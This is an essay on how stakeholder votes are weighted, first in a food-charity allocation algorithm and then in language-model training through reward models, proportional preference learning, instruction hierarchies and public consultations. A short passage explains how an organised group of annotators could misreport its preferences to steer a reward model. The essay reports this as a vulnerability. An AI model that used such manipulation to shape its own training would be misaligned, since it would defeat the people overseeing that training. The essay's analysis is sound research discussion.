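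Staff at recipient organisations have some advantages as representatives. A pantry worker sees many households, not just the one that a client knows well, and remembers what went to waste. But the representation was uneven. The seven organisations that served people had about 1,170 clients a month in total. One pantry served 500 of these and an after-school programme served 20, yet each had one model with three votes.

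Weighting the models by number of clients would create a different problem, because an organisation's size doesn't measure how badly its clients need the food. The largest pantry would get 43% of the votes among these seven organisations, although its clients' neighbourhood had a poverty rate of only 5%, the lowest of the seven.

The interests of organisations and clients can also differ. A manager with a small fridge may prefer regular, modest deliveries, while clients would accept the disorder to get more food. A manager can at best speak for that organisation's own clients, and nobody in the study spoke for hungry people whom no organisation served.

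Staff could reasonably represent clients if clients had chosen them, could question them and could replace them. Otherwise, the charity could at least check how well staff represent clients. Lee and colleagues note that clients may lack regular access to email or a phone, but they come to the pantry. If 50 of them answered the same pairs of questions on paper, the charity could see whether the staff's models predicted the clients' answers.

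### Control, responsibility and citizen panels

Giving the operator a large say keeps control with those who answer for the decision. Suppose the other groups outvote staff and choose a rule that assigns trips too long for drivers to accept. The food spoils, and the donor calls the charity, not the pantry worker who voted for the rule. It seems unfair to blame staff for a rule they opposed. But if staff have enough weight to prevent this, they can also overrule the people they serve, and clients can't dismiss them.

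Participants told Lee and colleagues that they felt responsible for the choices they made in building their models, which may well have made them more careful. But they weren't accountable, because nobody could require them to explain a bad result, and some had left before the rule was finished.

Lee and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement in which stakeholders' models inform the organisation but the organisation designs the rule. They recommend it when the organisation wants to keep full control. It makes accountability simple, since the charity can't blame a vote for its decision. But it lets the charity ignore its stakeholders, so the charity should at least publish the models and explain where its rule departs from them.

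A panel chosen by lot would be closer to the opposite extreme, since it resembles the people affected but is hard to sanction. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that if such panels made binding decisions, everyone else would have to defer to them blindly. A panel may begin as a fair sample of the public, but its members then hear evidence and may change their minds, while other people don't go through that process. Someone who disagrees with the result can't vote the members out, and can't assume they would have reached the same view had they taken part. Lafont would rather have panels inform and provoke a wider public debate than replace it.

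The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends panels chosen by lot in *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that elections also require most people to defer to a few, and that they tend to favour people who are unusually ambitious or well connected. Instead of elections, she would rely on checks such as rotation, public proceedings and the right of citizens outside the panel to propose laws or call for a referendum.

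Lafont's objection is strongest where the public already has some control that it would lose to a panel. Food-charity clients have very little, so they would lose less than voters would by letting a panel of clients decide. Drivers and staff would have stronger grounds to object, since they would have to carry out decisions made by people they couldn't question. Landemore's checks would also be harder to provide in a charity, where few people have time to follow a panel's work or organise a referendum.

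The charity could combine the two by asking a panel to recommend weights and requiring its board to adopt or reject them in public, with reasons. The panel would represent the people affected, and the board would remain available to answer questions after the panel disbanded. The board could still reject anything it disliked, but everyone could see if it repeatedly rejected recommendations that gave clients more say.

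### Satisfaction and the right to decide

A charity might hope to settle the matter by asking people which arrangement they would accept. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2025) tested how people felt about different voting systems. The researchers first interviewed ten journalists and media specialists, who helped choose a political video and explained how they would analyse it. These experts didn't vote, so the study can't show how people feel about giving experts more weight.

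The vote involved 114 US residents who used generative AI. They read a language model's account of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate and discussed it with a chatbot and with one another. They then allocated voting tokens among four proposals: leave the model as it was, add more specific facts, build in user feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions.

Sharma and colleagues varied people's voting power, but not by role. They randomly assigned people to four groups of 27 to 30. In two groups, everyone had the same number of tokens. In the other two, a fifth of the members held 80% of the tokens, as if they were early adopters of the technology. One group of each kind used weighted voting, in which each token counts as one vote. The other two used quadratic voting, in which the tokens spent on an option count as the square root of their number.

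The effect of unequal tokens depends heavily on the voting method. Take a group of 30 with 3,000 tokens, where six people have 400 each and the other 24 have 25 each. Under weighted voting, the six control 80% of the votes. Under quadratic voting, the number of votes a person casts for an option is the square root of the tokens they spend on it. If everyone puts all their tokens on one option, each of the six has 20 votes and each of the others has five. The six then have 120 votes in total, as do the other 24, so the six control only half.

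The table gives the average satisfaction with the process, out of 5.

| Voting method | Equal tokens | A fifth hold 80% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 3.89 | 4.17 |
| Weighted | 3.96 | 3.93 |

The highest score came from a group with unequal power, but each group had about 30 people, so the differences could easily be due to chance. On a separate measure of political equality, people rated the process clearly higher when tokens were equal (p < 0.001). They apparently noticed the inequality but were no less satisfied.

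Sharma and colleagues also suggest that early adopters with extra tokens influenced the outcome, because the gap between two of the proposals narrowed in the unequal groups. Their figures can't show this because they are averages of the percentage of tokens each person gave each proposal, so someone with 400 tokens counted no more than someone with 25. The narrower gap probably reflects ordinary variation between small groups. In all four groups, the proposal for more specific facts had the highest average.

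The participants also had little at stake. Each received $30, no developer had promised to act on the result, and some participants doubted that any would. A pantry that lost deliveries because staff held most of the votes might be much less relaxed about it.

Even a large, realistic study would show only that people accept a rule, which is legitimacy in the descriptive sense. Farzulla warns against inferring consent from a lack of resistance, because people may have nowhere else to go or find it hard to object. A pantry manager who depends on the charity's food, for example, has good reason not to complain about its algorithm. Conflict is also weak evidence that a body lacks the right to decide, since people may protest a decision that it had the right to make.

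Acceptance still matters to a charity, because drivers who think a rule is unfair can stop volunteering, and without drivers no food arrives. But a charity that claims a right to decide also has to give reasons that don't depend on whether people are satisfied. For example, it could point out that the people affected had a fair chance to take part and can change the arrangement later.

### What a charity can do about it

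Publishing the weights is the easiest remedy and gives critics something definite to challenge. The group totals alone (46% for staff and 24% for recipient organisations) could mislead them, because one staff model counted for about five recipient models. The charity could also publish how many past donations would have gone elsewhere under different weights. San Francisco's school district used a similar exercise in 2014, when Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student, simulated a plan to give local children priority over those from under-served neighbourhoods. His results suggested that the plan would hinder fair access, and Robertson and Salehi report that these results helped persuade policymakers to reject it.

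The software in the food-donation study showed the dispatcher each group's average ranking of an organisation, which at least makes it harder to overlook disagreement between recipients and staff. But an average can hide a split within a group. If four recipient models rank a pantry first and the other four rank it 101st, its average rank is 51, the same as if all eight ranked it 51st. Showing the highest and lowest ranks would reveal the difference.

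The software's explanations of its recommendations had a similar weakness. It highlighted every feature on which an organisation was in the top 10%. A pantry in a very poor neighbourhood would have "poverty rate" highlighted even if it ranked first mainly because it was close to the donor. To find the actual reason, a program could change one feature at a time and check whether the pantry still ranked first.

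When a person makes the final decision and gives reasons, there is someone to question, which no display can offer. This means little unless the person has enough time and authority to reject the recommendation. A dispatcher who handles 100 donations a day would spend an hour and 40 minutes on explanations if each took one minute. Requiring a written reason only when the dispatcher passes over the top-ranked organisation would be more practical. It would also create a record of how often staff overrule the vote, and in whose favour.

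But dispatchers can explain only their own part of the decision. They can tell a pantry that its fridge was full, but not why poverty counts for so little, because they didn't choose the weights. Someone with the power to change the weights has to explain that, and in most charities this would be the board.

Appeals would let those who lose out raise the problem themselves. People will have eaten the food by the time anyone hears the case, but the charity could still correct errors in the software's records, such as wrong opening hours, and put the pantry first in line for a later donation. Complaints about the rule itself are harder to resolve, and they shouldn't go to the staff who hold the largest share of the vote. The board could hear them together once or twice a year, with figures on which organisations keep losing. An organisation that relies on the charity may be reluctant to complain,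 so the board should look at those figures even when nobody appeals.

### When a model should stop voting

A model of someone's preferences can still be used to vote on their behalf long after they have stopped agreeing with it. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a developer describes a system for allocating resources in which many stakeholders' priorities changed greatly during the questioning. Someone might begin by thinking only about access to resources near home, then wonder while comparing options whether poverty and income should matter too, since other people might care about them. First answers may therefore be a poor guide to a person's considered opinion, yet they can be the only answers available from participants who leave early.

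Once someone has changed their mind, their old model probably should not keep its vote, because it was given a vote only for predicting what that person would choose, and it no longer predicts that. It is less clear whether a model should keep its vote after the person has left the role. A former driver may still hold the same opinions and know the routes better than a new driver, but no longer has to drive them.

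Removing models also shifts power between people and groups. In the field study, eight participants left early: three from recipient organisations, one volunteer and four donors. If the charity had deleted their models and kept each group's total votes, the two remaining donors would have had 5.5 votes each instead of 1.83. If it had cancelled the eight models' votes instead, staff would have held 46 of the remaining 80.5 votes, or 57%, gaining a majority nobody had proposed.

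*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* also notes that the definition of the best matching algorithm changes with the members available. A charity could reasonably accept this, since elected bodies change with their voters too. It would be worse if the rule stayed the same only because nobody had checked whether the people whose preferences were modeled still agreed with it.

The simplest safeguard is to give each model an expiry date. Each year, participants could answer 50 new questions, see where their model's answers differ from theirs, and then keep, retrain or withdraw it. Fifty questions would usually reveal a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60%, but not a fall to 75%. At the study's rate of $10 an hour, an hour from each of 23 people would cost $230.

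Finding people willing to return would probably be harder than paying them. Staff can renew their models during working hours, but volunteers and clients would have to use their own time. Fixed group totals would stop lapsed models from increasing the staff's share, but if only one donor renewed, that person would hold all 11 of the donors' votes. The charity could set a minimum number of models for each group and recruit replacements when a group fell below it.

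## Language models: weights that are set without a vote

Readers of the food-donation study can see that staff had 46 of the 100 votes. Companies that train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also combine many people's judgements, but their standard method produces no such figure. A person's influence depends on whom the company hires, how many judgements each person makes and how a program turns those judgements into one model.

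In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company pays annotators to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A program pools their choices to fit a reward model, which gives every possible answer a single score, no matter which annotators liked it. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores.

### Who counts in the pool

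If group g has N_g annotators who make c_g comparisons each, its share of the pool is

w_g = N_g c_g / (N₁c₁ + N₂c₂ + …).

Suppose 80 generalists make 100 comparisons each and 20 specialists make 600 each. The generalists are 80% of the annotators but supply 40% of the comparisons. The shares can also vary by topic. If only the specialists see medical questions, the generalists have no say in what counts as a good medical answer.

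Checks on the annotators' work can shift the weights again. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, mention that when annotators disagree about a label, developers may weight them by their estimated reliability. If that estimate depends on how often an annotator agrees with the others, holding unusual opinions reduces the annotator's weight.

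Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, write that annotators are often highly unrepresentative of the people who use language models. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, say that these models follow whichever preferences "annotation budgets happened to sample".

The reward model usually has no information about who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer answers that omit the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most customers get slightly better answers,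 but the students who need the money lose advice they depend on. The reward model can't learn that the best answer depends on income, because income isn't in its data.

### A reward model as a Borda count

Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that an annotator picks answer a over answer b is

P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))),

where u is the score. It works much like the formula given earlier for individual preference models, with a slightly different curve. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting it to pooled comparisons ranks the answers by Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others.

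The reason is fairly simple. When the fit is as good as possible, the average win rate that the formula predicts for each answer equals its average win rate in the data. A higher score always goes with a higher predicted average, so the scores and the real averages must put the answers in the same order. (A mild penalty on large scores, which the proof includes, doesn't change this.)

Suppose 60% of annotators like short answers best, then medium, then long. The other 40% like medium answers best, then long, then short. Everyone makes the same number of comparisons.

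| Answer | Wins against short | Wins against medium | Wins against long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The medium answer gets the highest score, although most annotators like the short one best. The fitted formula predicts that annotators will pick medium over short 58% of the time, but only 40% do. No single set of scores can match all three pairs, so the fit matches only the averages.

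A medium answer may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the company never chose Borda over other voting rules, and the result depends on which answers the annotators saw. If they had never seen a long one, the short answer would have won by 60% to 40%.

The majority could also get its way by misreporting its preferences. If it claimed to prefer long answers to medium ones, the averages would be 60% for short, 50% for long and 40% for medium. Siththaranjan and colleagues list this incentive among the method's vulnerabilities. An organised group of annotators might be able to exploit it.

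The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparison for every pair of answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, so it may resemble a Borda vote without always matching one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range is a sign that annotators disagreed or applied different standards. They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The method detected the conflict, and marking down answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers to trick prompts. A developer could use the method to find out where people disagree, but would still have to decide whose opinion should prevail.

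### Five stakeholders before and after tuning

Few companies have published how such training changes a model's treatment of different stakeholders, but researchers can test this when developers release versions of a model from both before and after it. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta: the base version, which has learned only to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow instructions and behave as its developer intends.

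Park wrote eight business scenarios and asked each version to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability by priority. The scenarios covered subjects such as dividends, moving a facility and responding to a crisis. In the cost-cutting scenario, shareholders ask for aggressive cuts, employees for no layoffs and customers for the same quality of service. Park listed the stakeholders in random order and collected 50 valid rankings per scenario from each version, or 400 in total. First place earned 5 points and last place 1, and Park divided these by 15 so that the weights in each ranking added up to 1.

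| Measure | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders in first place | 69% | 28% |
| Customers in first place | 8% | 42% |
| Shareholders' average place | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Customers' average place | 2.88 | 1.88 |
| Imbalance | 0.316 | 0.300 |

Imbalance is the total distance of the five average weights from 0.2, the weight each stakeholder would have if all five counted equally. Tuning shifted priority from shareholders, mainly to customers and employees, but left the weights almost as uneven as before. The imbalance figures are higher than they look because the maximum under this scoring method is 0.4, the score of a model that gives the same ranking every time.

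Park concludes that tuning replaced one bias with another. That describes the figures well, but it isn't clear that a score of 0 would be ideal, because the measure can't distinguish an unjustified bias from a reasoned priority. A model that ranked stakeholders at random would score 0, while one that consistently put employees first in decisions about layoffs would score badly.

The base version may also have been doing a different task, because a model that continues text will tend to reproduce the usual priorities of business writing, whereas a tuned model makes a recommendation. The comparison covers only one small model and eight scenarios, and it can't separate the effect of human feedback from that of the other tuning. Still, a company that used the tuned version to rank competing requests would be adopting priorities it hadn't chosen and probably hadn't measured.

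### Giving each opinion its share

A developer who doesn't want the most popular answer to win every time could try to have the model give each answer in proportion to its support. *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to attempt this without knowing who the annotators are. The method groups people by their favourite answer and estimates how large each group could be.

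For each answer, they find the rival that beats it most often and take the share of comparisons that the answer still wins against that rival:

uᵢ = the lowest value of P(answer i over answer j), for any other answer j.

Everyone whose favourite is answer i also prefers it to this rival, so that group can't be larger than uᵢ. The language model then gives answer i with probability uᵢ divided by the sum of all the u's.

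In the table above, the worst result against any rival is 60% for the short answer, 40% for the medium answer and 0% for the long answer. The model would therefore give the short answer 60% of the time and the medium answer 40% of the time, the same as the shares of annotators who like each best. A reward model would favour the medium answer every time.

The method doesn't always recover the shares. Suppose half the annotators rank the answers short, medium, long and the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison splits evenly, so each answer has a u of 50% and appears a third of the time, even though nobody ranks the medium one first. The data would look the same if half ranked them medium, short, long and the other half long, short, medium, so no method could distinguish the two cases using pairwise comparisons alone.

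Kim and colleagues prove that their rule satisfies four axioms:

- Moving an answer up in someone's ranking never makes it less likely.
- An answer that everyone prefers to another is at least as likely as the other.
- Each group's favourite appears with at least a certain fraction of the probability that the group's size would justify. The fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the u's, or two thirds in the last example.
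- A group with share w can't push its favourite above a probability of (w + 1)/2 by misreporting. For a 30% group, that limit is 65%.

Proportional shares conflict with another common requirement, that an option must always win if it beats every rival by majority vote. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, that requirement means the answer preferred by the other 49% is never chosen. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting, β, that lets the developer move gradually from proportional shares at β = 0 towards always choosing the answer with the highest u.

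They tested the method on the rankings that 1,297 people gave 20 films. With β at 0, the worst-served group got about 49% of its fair share, and under the standard method it got nothing. But the chosen film beat a random one in only 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% under the standard method. Groups also gained far less by misreporting under the new method, at least at low values of β.

The results for language models are much less impressive. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, using another language model to simulate two groups of annotators. They compared their method with direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows the share the worst-served group received, as a fraction of its fair share.

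| What the two groups disagreed about | New method, β = 0 | Direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Informativeness | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Style | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The new method also takes more compute to run. Kim and colleagues call the results encouraging initial evidence, but they mainly mean that the method works at this scale and that β has some effect.

Even a perfect version would reproduce only the opinions of the people in the pool. It groups people by their favourite answer, though they may have nothing else in common, so it doesn't give patients or employees a set share. A developer could give them one by recording each annotator's role and counting some comparisons more than others, but would then have to choose the weights openly.

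Matching the overall shares can also hide errors about particular groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) writes the population's answers as an average of each group's answers, weighted by group size. In its example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group choose option A, so half of all people do. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still produces the correct total of 50%, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

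### Instructions and values

Developers do publish a ranking of whose instructions a model should follow, which people can easily mistake for a ranking of whose interests matter most. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 generally gives the most weight to instructions from Anthropic, then from businesses that build products on Claude, then from users, but businesses can't direct Claude against their users' basic interests. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules at the top, followed by instructions from businesses and programmers, then from users.

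This order differs from role weights in how it settles conflicts. Under role weights, a group with 46% of the votes can lose to the others. Under the order, even a million users can't override a rule that the company has placed above them. The order also covers only instructions. If a charity tells its chatbot to discuss nothing but deliveries, a driver who wants help with a tax return must go elsewhere. But the charity's place in the order gives it no say in how the developer trained the model to weigh drivers' time against recipients' needs.

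The table separates the two kinds of power.

| Party | Power to instruct the model | Power over its default values |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highest | Chooses the principles, annotators and training method |
| Business customer | Within the developer's limits | Little, apart from taking its business elsewhere |
| User | Within both sets of limits | Some, if the developer trains on users' feedback |
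| Annotator | None | A share of the comparisons |
| Other people whom the answers affect | None | None, unless the developer asks them |

Park describes a similar arrangement in which vendors set the limits through training, organisations configure the system within them, and users ask the questions. To see how much freedom this leaves a business, Park gave several models 20 dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the choice is between monitoring it and stopping production. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. Where a model had at first favoured the more cautious option, the pressure changed the majority of its answers in 20 of 30 cases for the base Llama, 5 of 57 for the tuned Llama, 15 of 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 1 of 60 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

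Many people would be glad that a model doesn't drop a safety precaution because shareholders are impatient. The test also added background facts but no instructions to apply the company's own priorities. In the ranking experiment, Park didn't test whether a company could change the order by stating its own weights, which is what a charity would most need to know. Park's advice to test a model before buying it, and again after each update, makes sense either way.

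### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public about default values. In 2023, Anthropic invited a roughly representative group of Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic removed duplicates, altered the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the principles in training a model that it released.

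In 2025, OpenAI ran a larger consultation, asking more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge answers to questions on contested values. It compared their judgements with its Model Spec and revised some passages where the two differed. Participants could affect the rules for later models, but OpenAI decided which differences to act on.

A survey or vote of this kind usually counts its participants equally, but neither company promised them a fixed share of influence over the finished model. The resulting principles are only one part of the training. If the annotators' comparisons conflict with the principles, the model's behaviour may follow the comparisons, and readers could not tell this from the published principles.

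### Collective control

Bachmann and colleagues treat the whole AI system as a voting rule. It takes a question X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n stakeholders, and produces an answer:

Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ).

In their example, a chatbot helps school pupils find degree courses. The ten stakeholders are the education authorities, the parents' associations, and eight universities and colleges that each want the chatbot to feature their own programmes.

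They then ask which voting-theory conditions f should meet. One of the most basic is anonymity, which requires that a preference count the same whoever holds it and so rules out role weights. In the example, it would give the institutions eight votes out of ten on what to tell the pupils. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is a sensible requirement for AI, because a system may affect some people much more than others. A system could also meet it by ignoring everyone's preferences, which is more or less what a chatbot does if it takes none from stakeholders.

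Bachmann and colleagues think it more important that nobody be worse off for having stated their preferences. Researchers could check this by running the system with and without a college's input and counting how often the college prefers the answer given without it. That would at least make a vague promise to listen to stakeholders measurable. Bachmann and colleagues haven't yet tried this on a real system, and the result would depend heavily on the choice of test questions.

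Answering questions is only the last stage at which people could have a say in a language model. Bachmann and colleagues list earlier stages, from deciding whether to build the system at all to choosing the data, labels, design, training objectives and standard for release. The weights might reasonably differ between stages. For example, people living near a data centre could have a large say in how much energy training may use and almost none in how the chatbot describes degree courses.

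They want the public to settle these weights too, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers can't use technical arguments to override public input. This leads to the same regress as the food charity's vote on its weights. Their formula also leaves out the company, since the company decides what f is. This is realistic about who has power, but it means the stakeholders' weights matter only as long as the company keeps to them.

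### How much power a public process has

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels scale measures how much power an organisation has handed over in a particular area.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone |
| L1 | Gives advice that the organisation interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect unless the organisation changes or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria set in advance |
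| L3 | Makes binding decisions |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when certain conditions arise |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes |

They rate Anthropic's 2023 exercise as arguably L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set out beforehand how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it might reject them, and L3 if it had promised to adopt the outcome. OpenAI's consultation also left the final choice to the company, so it seems to be L1 too. The food charity's list of twelve organisations seems to be L1 by the same standard, since a dispatcher could ignore it.

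A process can reach a high level without being representative. Ovadya and colleagues place the decisions of Meta's Oversight Board on individual social-media posts at L4, although Meta didn't design the board to be representative. They therefore assess the quality of a process separately, including whether participants represent the public, have good information and can resist manipulation. They also warn that moving a poor process to a higher level can commit an organisation to a bad decision.

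The scale covers how power is divided between the organisation and the process, with little on how it is divided among participants. Ovadya and colleagues require only some kind of equality at an essential stage. The food charity might meet that requirement because its participants' proposals for the weights counted equally, even though their models' votes counted unequally.

### When the majority is wrong

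Kazeev and Phan object to training AI on combined preferences, however fair the weights. Majorities have often supported discrimination, and in some countries they still do. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which most people reject homosexuality or support the death penalty for leaving Islam. A system that faithfully represented these majorities would lend its authority to their views.

They would instead train AI to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it adapt to local opinion only within those limits. They argue that each limit can be tested without relying on public opinion. A forecast, for example, is right or wrong regardless of how many people like it, whereas people comparing answers tend to favor answers that match their own views.

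Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They report that 68% of Europeans think bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. That is an opinion about how things work, and many of the same people may hate these practices. A system trained on what people want could learn to oppose bribery.

The floor may also protect minorities less than Kazeev and Phan hope. They note that hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions and that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity, so lawfulness won't settle either question the way they want. They define lawfulness as predictable and impartial rules, but a cruel law can be both. Accuracy would help where a prejudice rests on false claims, but not where people agree on the facts and still think some people matter less than others. Explicit rights would deal with such cases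 more directly.

The main reply to their objection is that somebody has to choose the floor. If the public may not, developers or researchers will, and they can also be wrong and are harder to remove. Kazeev and Phan accept that their list comes from a particular tradition, and want developers to publish it and let others challenge it. But they still argue that a fair procedure can produce a bad norm. Bachmann and colleagues also concede this, and defend democratic control as a condition for meaningful control of AI rather than a guarantee of good results.

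The two positions are compatible if rights and standards of accuracy limit the options before anyone votes. Ovadya and colleagues similarly suggest that experts make the technical decisions and citizens, with expert advice, decide questions of value. Kazeev and Phan themselves leave a wide range of trade-offs to local opinion. In Park's cost-cutting scenario, the model could grant any of the five requests without lying or breaking the law, so these limits do not help rank them.
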